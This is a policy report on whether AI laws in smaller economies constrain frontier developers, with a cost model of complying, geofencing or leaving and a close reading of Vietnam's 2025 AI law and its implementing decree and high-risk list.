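# Do the AI laws of smaller economies constrain frontier AI developers?

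## Frontier developers, smaller markets and what counts as a constraint

Outside the United States, China and the European Union, Vietnam and South Korea have passed artificial intelligence laws that apply to foreign companies, and Malaysia, Indonesia and Australia are preparing their own. The companies that build the most capable AI systems do most of that work elsewhere, chiefly in the United States. These laws may lead them to add a notice to an app or file a form with a ministry. They may also change how the companies train and test their models, which is a much more ambitious goal.

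A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, interpret images and carry out long tasks. There are few of them. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) are American, and DeepSeek is Chinese. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for a planned sale of shares, describes a typical arrangement in which the company is incorporated in Delaware and has its main office in San Francisco. A regulator in Hanoi or Canberra therefore deals with a firm whose directors, engineers and main assets are outside its jurisdiction.

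In this report, a smaller economy is a country whose market makes up a small share of a frontier developer's revenue. South Korea qualifies even though it is among the fifteen or so largest economies in the world, as do Australia, Canada, Brazil and the countries of Southeast Asia. The EU does not qualify, because its members legislate as a bloc.

Most countries get frontier models only as a service from abroad, mainly because the models cost so much to develop. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, more than its revenue that year, and has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, as Almazora reported in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026). Only a small number of countries can develop such models themselves, according to OpenAI's company post *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*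 (2026). OpenAI has an interest in saying this because it sells to the governments of countries that can't, but the sums involved make the claim easy to believe.

When a user in Jakarta types a question into an app, the question goes to a data center that may be in another country, which sends back the answer. Software companies connect their own products to the same models through a programming interface. Access often goes through a third company. Distribution partners such as Amazon and Google brought in about 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 sales, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese financial site's report on Anthropic's prospectus.

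Two arrangements depart from this pattern. DeepSeek and Meta have published the weights of some models (the numbers that training produces), so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy locally. The law then applies to whoever runs the copy. OpenAI offers to help governments build data centers in their own countries and to supply a customized ChatGPT. This puts the servers and stored data within a government's physical reach, though the model remains OpenAI's.

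### Four points where a law can apply

The earliest point at which a law could apply is training. A developer feeds text, code and images into a network and adjusts its weights to improve its predictions, then trains it further by rewarding the behavior the developer wants. A law could require the developer to keep records of the training data, or to notify the regulator once the training run passes a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold.

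After training a model, the developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with weapons or with breaking into computer systems. The developer then chooses safeguards and decides whether to release the model. These steps, together with how the developer reports incidents, make up its safety practice. A law could require a risk assessment before release, or prescribe particular tests.

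The developer builds a product around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a model plus standing instructions, filters, buttons, notices and a price. A law could require this product to label generated images or show a warning in the local language. A law could also apply to the user's account, by setting a minimum age, requiring proof of identity or dictating where the company keeps its records.

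A developer can vary the product and the account by country because ordinary software sets both each time someone connects. For a brief on its Indian users, Anthropic sorted 975,160 conversations from one week in November 2025 by country, using the internet addresses they came from. The same information is enough to switch off a feature for everyone who appears to be in Malaysia. This is called geofencing, which means turning a service or feature off, or changing it, only for users who appear to be in a given country. Users can get around it by routing their traffic through a server abroad, but it is cheap and customers elsewhere never notice it.

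Training is hard to divide by country because one run produces one set of weights, which serves users everywhere. A developer could fine-tune a national version by giving the model a shorter extra round of training, but it would then have to test, host and update a second model, and the original training data would still have influenced both. Testing is even harder to divide. Once a company has found out whether its model can help someone make a pathogen, the answer is the same for Vietnam and Texas. Release can be partly divided, because a developer can launch a model in most of the world and hold it back in one place.

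OpenAI's written policy sets about the same limit. Its *Model Spec* (2025), the public document on how the company intends its models to behave, contains "red-line principles" on human safety and human rights. OpenAI says these apply to every deployment, including those it builds with governments, and rule out helping with weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or mass surveillance. Localization may change language and tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law requires ChatGPT to omit something, ChatGPT is supposed to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. An early pilot, a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, adds local curricula and teaching methods.

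The policy states OpenAI's own intentions, and OpenAI can change it. Its promise to flag omissions covers only products that OpenAI itself offers to consumers, so a firm that builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model has made no such promise. Still, the policy shows that one large developer expects to accommodate national law at the product level.

### How small one market is

Anthropic's revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025 and $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). According to Eastmoney, about a third of the 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, which is roughly $1.5 billion from all other countries combined.

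Use of Claude.ai, the company's consumer service, is a rough guide to the split among those countries. *Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike, 2026) puts the United States at 21.6 percent of use in 2025, India at 7.2 percent, and Brazil, Japan and South Korea at 3.7 percent each. Australia ranks eleventh, with 1.6 percent, according to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic reveals Australia accounts for 1.6% of global Claude usage*.

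Even these shares probably overstate what the smaller markets are worth. Users outside the United States accounted for nearly four-fifths of use but only a third of revenue. If that third divides in proportion to use, South Korea was worth about 1.6 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or some $70 million, and Australia less than half of that. The estimate is crude, because Koreans and Australians can afford to pay more than the average foreign user, and because subscriptions brought in less than a fifth of revenue, so most of the money came from business that consumer use may track poorly. But South Korea's share would have to be several times larger to match that of Anthropic's largest customer. Almazora reported that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue that year, so the larger must have supplied more than a tenth.

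High use per person does not make a small country a large market. By July 2026 Australia led the world in Claude use relative to population, at more than six times the expected level, as Tarre reported in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (2026). But with about 0.3 percent of the world's people, it would still generate only around 2 percent of total use. In Southeast Asia, either a small population or low use can limit the market. In a September 2025 report, Anthropic put use in Singapore, which has few people, at 4.6 times what its population would predict, and use in Indonesia, which has a great many, at 0.36 times.

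The developers' revenue is also growing fast enough to offset the loss of a small market. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.731 billion to $11.555 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to Rijo. Losing a market worth 1.6 percent of its revenue would have reduced the second-quarter total by about $185 million, compared with growth of $6.8 billion. OpenAI grew more slowly. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates in its profile *OpenAI* that the company's revenue rose from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion over the same two quarters. A market with the same 1.6 percent share would have brought OpenAI a little over $100 million in the second quarter.

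### Grading what a law achieves

A five-step scale from 0 to 4 distinguishes the possible outcomes. The table uses invented examples to show what each step means.

| Step | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Changes nothing | A law takes effect and the company goes on offering the same service on the same terms |
| 1 | Complies nominally | The company registers with a ministry and names a local representative; the app stays as it was |
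| 2 | Changes the product in that country only | Users in the country see a label on generated images; users elsewhere do not |
| 3 | Changes the product worldwide | The company puts the label on images for everyone, to avoid running two versions |
| 4 | Changes training, safety testing or release decisions | The company adds a test for a dangerous ability and holds back the model everywhere until it has the results |

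Nominal compliance means meeting a law's formal demands without changing the product or how the company makes it. The term does not imply wrongdoing, since a developer may already do what the law requires.

Withdrawal, a company's own decision to stop offering a service or feature in a country, counts as step 2 however drastic it feels to local users, because the product changes only there. A launch that comes months later in one country than in the rest of the world is also step 2. When a government blocks a service, the grade depends only on what the developer then does to get back in. An incident report to a new regulator is step 1 if the company just sends a copy of what it already writes, and step 4 if it has to start looking for incidents that it used to ignore.

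The scale measures how far into the company a law reaches, not how much good it does. Many harms arise in the product, and a government can address them there. If an image tool lets people make sexual pictures of their classmates, a filter that works only in South Korea protects students there from most local misuse. A local representative gives people somewhere to send complaints. An age check, if it works, keeps children off a service however the underlying model was developed. For purposes like these, legislators may have wanted only step 2.

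Withdrawing a model from one country does little to protect that country from dangers that cross borders. If a model can guide an amateur through an attack on a hospital's computers, switching it off in Malaysia doesn't protect a Malaysian hospital from an attacker who is in another country, or appears to be. The hospital is safer only if the developer finds the ability in testing and puts safeguards on the model everywhere (step 4). A country's AI law can therefore serve its consumers well while barely changing its exposure to the gravest risks.

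### Whose law caused the change?

Suppose a developer begins testing its models for such abilities in the same year that a smaller economy makes the tests compulsory. The law may have caused the change, or the developer may have been responding to a European rule, an American state law, a large customer's contract or its own alarm at what the model could do. Anyone who credits the smaller country's law therefore has to check what larger markets required at the time.

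The useful cases for judging whether a smaller economy's law constrains a developer involve a divergent rule, a legal requirement that differs from what the developer already does to satisfy larger markets. If a country copies an EU provision and a developer fully complies, that is weak evidence of the country's own influence. It may be better evidence of the Brussels Effect, in which one market's rules spread abroad because companies prefer a single standard or other governments imitate the rules.

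At step 2, the cause of a change can mostly be inferred from where it appears. If a label appears only in South Korea, the rest of the world serves as a comparison group, and South Korean law or pressure from its regulators is the obvious explanation. At steps 3 and 4 the developer changes what everyone gets, so there is no comparison group. The inquiry is therefore biased toward local changes, which are easier to attribute than deep ones. A thin record at step 4 is partly what one would expect even if smaller countries had some influence there.

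Other evidence may suggest that a country's law changed a developer's behavior. The developer might adopt a test or deadline that only that law contains, act after the country legislates but before any larger market does, or state its reasons. None of these is conclusive. Companies often act before a law takes effect, which makes the timing hard to interpret. They also lobby, and a legislature may soften a bill until it requires only what the industry was already doing, so companies comply fully without changing anything. And a company speaking to a regulator has a strong incentive to credit that regulator's law.

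If five smaller markets share a requirement, they might also together lead a developer to make a worldwide change that none of them could have obtained alone, and the change should then be attributed to the group.

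## How a developer chooses between complying, geofencing and leaving

When a smaller economy's rule differs from those elsewhere, a developer has to decide whether the market is worth keeping and, if so, whether to make the same changes for customers in other countries. Most of the theory comes from studies of the European Union, a market that few companies can do without. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the idea of a Brussels Effect in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). The same theory mostly gives reasons to expect no such effect from a country the size of Malaysia or South Korea.

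### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, lists five conditions that must all hold for one market's rules to spread to others through companies' own choices. The market must be large. Its government must be able to write and enforce rules, and must want strict ones. The rules must apply to something that can't move out of the government's reach. Keeping separate versions for separate markets must be impossible or unprofitable for companies. Bradford thinks only the EU currently meets all five conditions.

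**Market size.** A company's response depends on the market's share of its sales. European rules on recycling cars barely affected American carmakers, which sold almost nothing in Europe, while Japanese and Korean carmakers adjusted. Europe supplies 22 percent of Meta's revenue and 24 percent of Apple's, according to *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025), an opinion piece for Competition Policy International by Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform. South Korea supplied perhaps 1.6 percent of Anthropic's revenue, on the rough estimate given earlier. Even Britain has proved too small to get companies to meet separate rules for its market. It launched its own safety mark for goods but has had to keep accepting the European mark for most products, because many firms would not go through a second assessment just for British customers.

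Regulatory capacity requires expertise, money and the power to shut out a company that refuses to comply. Bradford wrote in 2014 that many Asian economies were growing faster than their ability to enforce rules. That is a poor description of South Korea today, but AI institutions are still weak in most places. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions found were in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on the results. South Korea's AI law is binding, but its fines are very small compared with a frontier developer's revenue.

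A company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the laxer ones too, so a smaller economy that copies the EU adds little constraint. But different countries may be strictest on different points. Bradford notes that a company unable to separate its markets may then have to follow a combination of rules stricter than any one government required. This is probably a small country's best chance to constrain developers, since it needs to be strictest on only one point. Few have tried this with safety testing. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU that legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

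A rule is harder to avoid when its target can't move. Capital can leave a country with strict rules, but consumers mostly stay, so rules about what users see, such as South Korea's requirement to label generated images, meet this condition. Rules about training don't, because developers can train elsewhere. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold) gives the example of Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law was more permissive, and also offered the service to Europeans. Frontier developers don't need to move, because they already train their models abroad. A smaller economy can therefore regulate training only indirectly, by making access to its market depend on what the developer did elsewhere.

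**A product that can't be divided.** In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) says that this condition is the most important to the analysis. The obstacle to dividing a product may be legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, American approval made no difference, because two companies can't merge in one place and stay separate in another. The obstacle may also be technical, as when Google struggled to isolate its European data. Or it may be economic. Dow Chemical and other American manufacturers brought all their production into line with European chemical rules when making separate products would have cost too much. DVDs, by contrast, carry region codes that let distributors vary content and price by region, so a rule about DVDs can easily stay local.

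An AI model is harder to vary by market than the app built on it, which helps explain a disagreement that Schwab and colleagues describe. Christoph (2026) argues that a developer can cheaply sell an identical model everywhere and vary only the documents that come with it. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so the companies that signed the code will find it cheaper to follow it worldwide. But Christoph makes an exception for frontier models whose risks can be reduced only by changing the model, which brings the two positions closer.

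### One product or two

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, used Bradford's theory to forecast the effects of the EU's AI Act, then a draft. They asked when a company would offer the version made for Europe everywhere, and when it would keep two versions. Their answer depends largely on how early in development the versions have to split.

Making a separate version of a product for one market, or forking it, costs little if the versions diverge late in development. Tesla, for example, used a software update to reduce what its Autopilot could do in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Telling users that they are talking to a machine also requires only a late fork, because the developer just has to edit the interface. A rule that requires different training data or a more robust model calls for an early fork, which can mean a second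 training run, so the developer may prefer to sell the compliant model everywhere.

The choice also depends on running costs. Extending content moderation to more countries is expensive because the number of moderators grows with the number of users. Internal procedures cost little to extend, since one quality-management system can cover the whole company. A study for the European Commission put the cost of a new system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year, which is trivial for a frontier developer.

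Siegmann and Anderljung expected geofencing to cost little, since regulators would probably accept a reasonable check of internet addresses. It would cost more if a regulator punished every mistake. A company that already runs separate versions of its product can add another local difference cheaply. Data localization laws force some of this separation by requiring companies to handle one country's data apart from the rest. A government that requires local storage may therefore make it easier for a developer to comply with its next demand in that country alone.

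They also describe how a local rule can have effects abroad even when the rule itself doesn't spread. If a mandatory risk assessment in one country uncovers a fault, the company may feel obliged to fix it everywhere, especially if an American court could later ask why it left a known fault in place. This may be the cheapest way for a smaller economy to change safety practice, because the developer pays only for the test until the test finds something. They add that a company might respond by separating its products further, so that a fault in one market is weaker evidence of faults in the others.

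Siegmann and Anderljung were tentative about foundation models, their term for general-purpose models on which others build products. The draft Act did not yet cover such models. They thought European requirements might spread if developers could not comply without fundamental changes, and if the market for high-risk uses grew. They estimated the EU's share of the world AI market at 15 percent or more. They published this in August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

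Later writers have mostly expected the EU AI Act to have less influence abroad. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, predicts that it will be less influential than the EU's data protection law, because companies may sell different versions and many governments want their own rules. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, expects it to be one of several approaches from which regulators elsewhere borrow selectively. Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, thinks the Brussels effect has already weakened for AI as governments compete through subsidies and export controls and seek their own national models. Lancieri and colleagues predict fragmentation with occasional cooperation, and note that Apple and Meta have held back AI models from Europe.

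These are largely forecasts as well. Crum and Almada both say it is too early for an empirical test, and they are as concerned with whether governments will copy the Act as with what developers do. Still, if there is serious doubt that the mechanism works for a market with 15 percent of world demand, a country with 1 or 2 percent can't count on it.

### Comparing the five options

In a simple model of this choice, the developer can ignore the law, comply nominally, make a local variant of its product, change the product worldwide, or leave the market. All amounts are per year.

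| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | Profit at stake: revenue from the country minus the cost of serving its users |
| q | Chance that the regulator acts against a developer that ignores the law |
| r | Chance that it acts against a developer that complies only nominally (lower than q) |
| F | Cost to the developer if the regulator acts: fines, legal fees and sales lost during a block |
| N | Cost of nominal compliance, such as filings and a local representative |
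| V | Fixed cost of building and maintaining a local variant |
| W | Cost of changing the product worldwide, including any custom lost elsewhere |
| E | Cost of the precedent: what other governments demand after seeing the developer give way |

P excludes the cost of training the existing AI model, because the developer bears that cost whether or not it serves this country. E can be negative if a reputation for cooperating wins the developer friendlier treatment elsewhere. The decision model assumes that a local variant or a worldwide change satisfies the regulator completely.

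| Option | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Ignore the law | P − qF |
| Comply nominally | P − N − rF |
| Make a local variant | P − V − E |
| Change the product worldwide | P − W − E |
| Leave | 0 |

A worldwide change is the best choice only if it beats each of the other four options:

- It beats a local variant if W < V.
- It beats leaving if W + E < P.
- It beats ignoring the law if W + E < qF.
- It beats nominal compliance if W + E < N + rF.

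These inequalities put Bradford's conditions in terms of money. Market size determines P, and regulatory capacity determines q, r and F. A rule is strict if V and W are well above zero, and a product is hard to divide if V is greater than W. If users or the service can easily escape the rule, the regulator has little to act against, and q and r fall.

A small country's influence is limited because the developer can leave. If we ignore E and assume that South Korea accounts for 1.6 percent of a developer's worldwide profit, a change that would cost 2 percent of worldwide profit isn't worth making just to stay in South Korea, however well the law is drafted or enforced. Higher fines can't raise this limit. They make it more expensive to ignore the law, but the developer leaves once every way of staying costs more than P.

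Below the ceiling, the developer's choice depends on enforcement. Nominal compliance is the most attractive option because paperwork is cheap and usually lowers the risk of a penalty. A government that wants more than paperwork has to raise r, the chance of catching a developer whose forms are in order but whose product hasn't changed. This requires staff who can examine a model or at least judge the developer's own tests.

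### One country, then ten

The numbers in this example are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars a year. A country requires developers to train their models to refuse a category of requests that the models currently answer. Changing the model worldwide would cost 60 (W). A local variant would cost 120 (V), because the developer would have to maintain and test a second model. Paperwork costs 2 (N), enforcement costs the developer 40 when it happens (F), and the precedent costs 10 (E). The regulator acts against 40 percent of companies that ignore the law (q) and 25 percent of those that comply only on paper (r).

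The expected cost of ignoring the law is therefore 16, which is 40 percent of 40. Nominal compliance costs 12, made up of 2 for the paperwork and 10 for the remaining risk.

Suppose that ten countries have laws of this kind. Two are worth 100 each to the developer, three are worth 50 each and five are worth 10 each, for a total of 400. The first three columns show the payoffs when the developer deals with one country alone. The last column shows the payoffs if all ten adopt the same rule, so that one variant or one worldwide change satisfies them all.

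| Option | One country worth 100 | One country worth 50 | One country worth 10 | All ten, same rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the law | 84 | 34 | −6 | 240 |
| Comply nominally | **88** | **38** | −2 | 280 |
| Make a local variant | −30 | −80 | −120 | 270 |
| Change worldwide | 30 | −20 | −60 | **330** |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |

If a single country's market brings in 50, changing the model for it would cost more than that. The developer therefore files its paperwork and keeps operating there without changing the model. This is step 1 on the scale set out earlier.

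If all ten countries adopt the same rule, the worldwide change still costs 70, including the precedent, but it now protects a profit of 400 and removes the risk of enforcement in all ten. It becomes the best option, and the outcome moves to step 4. The developer also stays in the five smallest countries, because the new model already meets their rule and serving them costs nothing extra.

If the ten countries adopt different rules, each requiring its own change to the model, the developer decides country by country, using the first three columns. It complies nominally in the five larger countries and leaves the five smallest, for a total of 290. The governments have passed just as many laws, with the same penalties, but no model has changed and five countries have lost the service.

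Lancieri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without numbers. In their account, companies respond to regulation by complying, evading or withdrawing, and the government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its law abroad. When laws differ, a company has to study each one and adapt its product to it, and its users can end up split across separate regional services. These burdens reduce the advantage of scale, and in extreme cases the company gives up on a market.

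A common rule isn't enough if enforcement is weak. Suppose that regulators catch only 10 percent of companies that comply on paper, instead of 25 percent. Nominal compliance then costs 6 per country, or 60 for all ten, and is worth 340 to the developer, compared with 330 for the worldwide change. Each government may be tempted to leave the expensive inspections to the other nine, which would lead to this result. The developer would also go back to nominal compliance in the larger countries and leave the small ones if giving way set a precedent that cost it more than 50 in new demands elsewhere.

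The example also depends on the rule requiring an early fork. Suppose the rule instead required labels on generated images, with a local variant costing 1, a worldwide change costing 5 and no cost from the precedent. A country worth 50 would get its own variant, because the developer's payoff would be 49, against 45 for the worldwide change. Ten countries with the same rule would also get a variant, since one geofenced label costs less than changing the product for everyone. Even ten different labeling rules would cost only 10 in total, and the developer would stay in the smallest markets. Governments gain most from acting together when they want changes to the model, since each may already have enough influence alone to get changes to the local product.

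### Is leaving ever worth it?

There is a good argument that companies should almost never leave. According to Competition Policy International's piece, a manufacturer that finds European rules too onerous can ship its goods elsewhere, but a digital service has no goods to divert. It can already reach customers in other countries, and adding a user costs it almost nothing, so it can't make up the revenue it would lose by leaving Europe. Until recently, according to the piece, many technology companies that threatened to leave or hold back services backed down.

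In the model, low running costs mean that P is close to the country's full revenue. A developer will then accept a rule that costs little to follow, even in a very small market, as the labeling example shows. But low running costs don't reduce the fixed cost of a variant or the risk of a large penalty, and neither is necessarily smaller in a smaller market. The argument is therefore strongest for Europe and weakest for a country that brings in $10 million a year.

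It also fits AI less well than most software. Answering questions takes a lot of computing power, so a developer short of chips can sell the capacity it frees in one country to customers in another, much as a manufacturer diverts its goods. P is then only the difference between what the two groups of customers would bring in. AI services also depend less on connections between users than social networks do, as Lancieri and colleagues note, so a Canadian user loses nothing if a chatbot closes in Malaysia.

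If a rule makes one feature expensive, such as image generation, the developer can also withhold just that feature and keep the rest of its business in the country. It then gives up only the profit from that feature, which may be a small part of P. Withheld or delayed features should therefore be much more common than complete departures, and both should be more common in small countries than in Europe.

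The model leaves out several pressures that could change these results, including public opinion and objections from employees. Bradford says that some companies can't risk suggesting that they care less about other consumers than about Europeans, and Siegmann and Anderljung recall the criticism of Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries. A developer that protects teenagers in Australia may struggle to explain why it doesn't protect those in Brazil. Employees at several large technology firms have objected to what their company does. They might press for a safeguard to apply everywhere, or urge the company to leave a country rather than help its government censor users.

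A developer's investment plans can give a small country much more influence than current sales there would. A developer that wants to build a data center needs land, power and permits, and once the data center is built, the government can seize it. Yearly profit also understates what a fast-growing market may be worth in ten years. And a developer that leaves may lose its customers there to a rival, which is a good reason to stay even in a year when compliance costs more than the country brings in.

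## Vietnam's AI law and the drafts in the rest of Southeast Asia

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on December 10, 2025, with 429 of 434 deputies in favor, according to Viet Nam News' *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025). The law took effect on March 1, 2026. It has only 35 articles and leaves most of the detail to the government. Decree 142, which the government issued on April 30, sets out how companies classify their AI systems, mark content and report incidents. Decision 33, which a deputy prime minister signed on June 30, lists the uses of AI that count as high-risk. A foreign developer has to read all three, and the decree and the decision each narrow its obligations.

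### Does it apply to a company in San Francisco?

According to the English translation on the government's news portal, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law covers Vietnamese and foreign organizations that take part in AI activities in Vietnam. It assigns duties by role. A developer designs, trains or fine-tunes a model or system and directly controls the method, the training data or the weights. A provider puts a system into use under its own name, regardless of who built it. A deployer uses a system in its professional or commercial work.

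OpenAI is both the developer and the provider of ChatGPT. But if a software firm in Hanoi builds an app on an OpenAI model and sells it under its own brand, the firm is the provider and OpenAI is only the developer. Providers and deployers carry most of the obligations, as the law firm Baker McKenzie points out, while developers have little more than a general duty to respond to incidents.

It isn't certain that running a chatbot from abroad counts as an AI activity in Vietnam. Atsumi & Sakai's *Key Highlights of the Decree Implementing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Japanese law firm's guide, notes that Decree 142 doesn't expressly say whether it covers overseas providers that supply Vietnamese customers directly. An earlier draft of the law, the National Assembly's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), dated October 10, covered any activity that affected users or organizations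 in Vietnam, wherever it took place, but the final law omits those words. Still, the final law places duties on foreign providers whose high-risk systems reach Vietnam, which suggests that serving the country from abroad can be enough, so a cautious developer would assume that its chatbot is covered.

### What a general chatbot provider must do

A frontier developer that offers the Vietnamese public a chatbot that writes text and generates images must first classify it as high, medium or low risk. The law defines high risk broadly, as the capacity to cause significant harm to life, health, rights or national security. Decree 142 narrows this definition. Its Article 6, which Nam Dương reproduces in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, makes a system high-risk only if it is on the prime minister's list, and general chatbots are not on it.

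One entry that comes close covers systems that support students' independent study under the school curriculum, draw on uncontrolled data and operate on a scale large enough to affect many learners. It probably doesn't cover a general chatbot that teenagers happen to use for homework, because nobody designed it around the curriculum. But it might well cover a version built for Vietnamese schools, like the one OpenAI has piloted in Estonia.

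A system that isn't on the list is medium-risk if it could confuse, influence or manipulate people who don't realize that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output. ChatGPT could meet this test because its images can fool people who come across them elsewhere, although a developer could argue that nobody mistakes ChatGPT itself for a person. Atsumi & Sakai also list direct interaction with users among the features that may point to medium risk. US business groups seem to accept this reading. Their letter of May 20 to Vietnam's prime minister, BSA's *U.S. Business Community Concerns Regarding Decree Guiding the Implementation of the Law* (2026), gives generative AI as an example of a medium-risk system.

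The provider of a medium-risk system has to prepare a file before launch. *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), a guide by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, lists the contents: the system's purpose, the setting in which it will operate, the people it affects, its main types of input data and its risk controls. The provider generally doesn't have to hand over source code, weights or raw training data, and it can use equivalent documents that follow international standards. Frontier developers already publish long reports on their main models, so they could produce most of the file by copying and translating from those reports.

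The provider then notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology by filing a self-declaration through a national online portal. The portal automatically issues an identification code and a confirmation, and no official has to approve the classification first. On June 5, more than a month after the decree took effect, the portal had not opened and the ministry had not announced another formal way to file, so a company launching a new chatbot that week had no working channel for the required notification.

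Some duties concern the product itself. The provider must design the chatbot so that users know they are dealing with AI, and must put machine-readable marks, such as metadata or a digital signature, in the images, audio and video it generates. The EU's AI Act has a similar marking rule, which also covers text. A developer that meets the EU rule should need few changes for Vietnam.

Deployers have to put visible labels on content that imitates real people or recreates real events, with exceptions for technical editing and internal use. Someone who posts a fake video for personal, non-commercial reasons isn't a deployer under the law. The business groups asked the government to make clear that the duty falls on whoever publishes the content, because a chatbot's provider can't track every image after a user downloads it.

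After a serious incident, such as a death, major property damage or disruption of essential services, the developer and provider must fix, suspend or recall the system and tell the authorities. The provider must send a first report within 72 hours for an urgent incident or five working days for any other serious incident, and a follow-up within 15 days. This could require a company to set up a new reporting process, particularly if it doesn't already track harm to users in Vietnam.

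However, the law defines an incident as something that happens while a system is operating. If a developer finds before release that a model can help someone make a pathogen, it has no incident to report.

Under Vietnam's AI law, only foreign providers of high-risk systems must have a legal contact point in the country. If their system also needs outside certification, they must have a commercial presence or an authorized representative there. The chatbot's provider therefore doesn't need a local representative under this law, although Vietnam's separate data storage rules can require a local presence.

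Most of this is nominal compliance, step 1 on the scale from 0 to 4. But the government also has stronger powers. Inspectors can demand technical files, system logs and even training data to find the cause of a violation or incident, and the ministry can order a provider to suspend a system. A request for training data would be far more intrusive than anything in the routine filing, but the law limits such requests to what is necessary and proportionate, which gives a developer grounds to resist.

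### When a bank approves loans with the same model

Now suppose that a Vietnamese bank buys access to the model behind the chatbot. It builds a system that scores applicants, judges whether they can repay and approves or rejects their loans. LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a legal database's translation, puts such a system on the high-risk list if it meets three conditions:

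- The system makes the final decision to grant or refuse credit.
- The bank acts on that decision without separate approval by a credit officer.
- The loan reaches a threshold set by the State Bank of Vietnam.

If the bank runs the system under its own name, it is both provider and deployer. It must assess whether the system meets the law's requirements before using it, though it may do the assessment itself. It must also manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs and make sure people can intervene. If the model's developer had sold the bank a finished loan-approval product under the developer's own brand, the developer would be the provider. It would have the provider's share of these duties and need a contact point in Vietnam.

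The bank can easily take the system off the list by having a credit officer independently approve each loan. The government may want exactly that, and it could protect borrowers if the officer really reviews the application. But the developer keeps selling the same model, because only the bank's procedure changes.

A developer could still lose money if a bank's loan system goes wrong. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer, in this case the bank, must compensate the victim unless the victim intentionally caused all of the damage or there was a force majeure or emergency. The bank can then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer, subject to any agreement between them. A frontier developer has much more bargaining power than most banks in Vietnam, and if it sells access on standard terms, it can use those terms to limit what the bank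 recovers. The liability rule is therefore a weak incentive to make the model safer.

The October draft would have helped the bank more by requiring developers and providers of general-purpose models to give their business customers the technical information, test documents and tools needed to comply. The final law contains no equivalent duty, so the bank has to negotiate for this information.

### Forty-six high-risk uses

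Thirty-one of the 46 entries in Decision 33 concern transport, most of them aviation. They include systems that route flights, refuel aircraft and detect debris on runways. Seven concern ethnic policy and religion, including one for software that automatically stops someone's benefits on suspicion of fraud. Education has three entries, healthcare and banking have two each, and the courts have one.

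Only six entries require certification by an outside body. Four are in ethnic affairs and religion, one covers surgical robots that act without a professional confirming each adjustment, and one covers large-scale biometric identification in certain civil cases. Foreign providers need a commercial presence or authorized representative only for these six. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to sell any of these systems under their own names.

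Many entries on Vietnam's list of high-risk AI systems apply only if nobody reviews the system's output before it takes effect (Tilleke & Gibbins, *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). This condition is sensible for regulating AI in an airport or a benefits office, but it does little about a model that can find flaws in software or explain how to make a weapon, because the danger comes from what the model can do for its user, whether or not an official later reviews a decision.

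Decree 142 classifies AI systems, and it covers an AI model only as a component of a particular system. Training a more powerful model therefore doesn't change anyone's obligations, and the classification has no compute threshold for models. A developer that puts the new model into its existing chatbot has to review the chatbot's classification only if the change significantly alters the risk. The chatbot would probably remain medium-risk, since that category depends on whether users might be deceived.

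The law prohibits using data to train AI in violation of Vietnamese rules on personal data or intellectual property. A company that trains its models in the United States has a strong argument that this ban doesn't apply to it, because the law governs AI activities in Vietnam. The law also requires important applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure, according to a list that the prime minister is to issue. A developer that serves its models only from its own data centers abroad could lose the customers that run those applications. It might agree to host a model in Vietnam to keep them. That would be a significant commercial concession, but it wouldn't require the developer to test the model any differently.

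### The duties that Vietnam dropped

The October draft would have regulated frontier models directly. Developers and suppliers of general-purpose models would have had to assess the models' risks, publish basic information about their abilities and limits, keep technical records and monitor them in use. Stricter duties would have applied to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose wide reach or great capability could do damage across the economy or society. A model could have qualified because of its influence, because it passed a technical threshold that the government would set, or because a national AI commission designated it.

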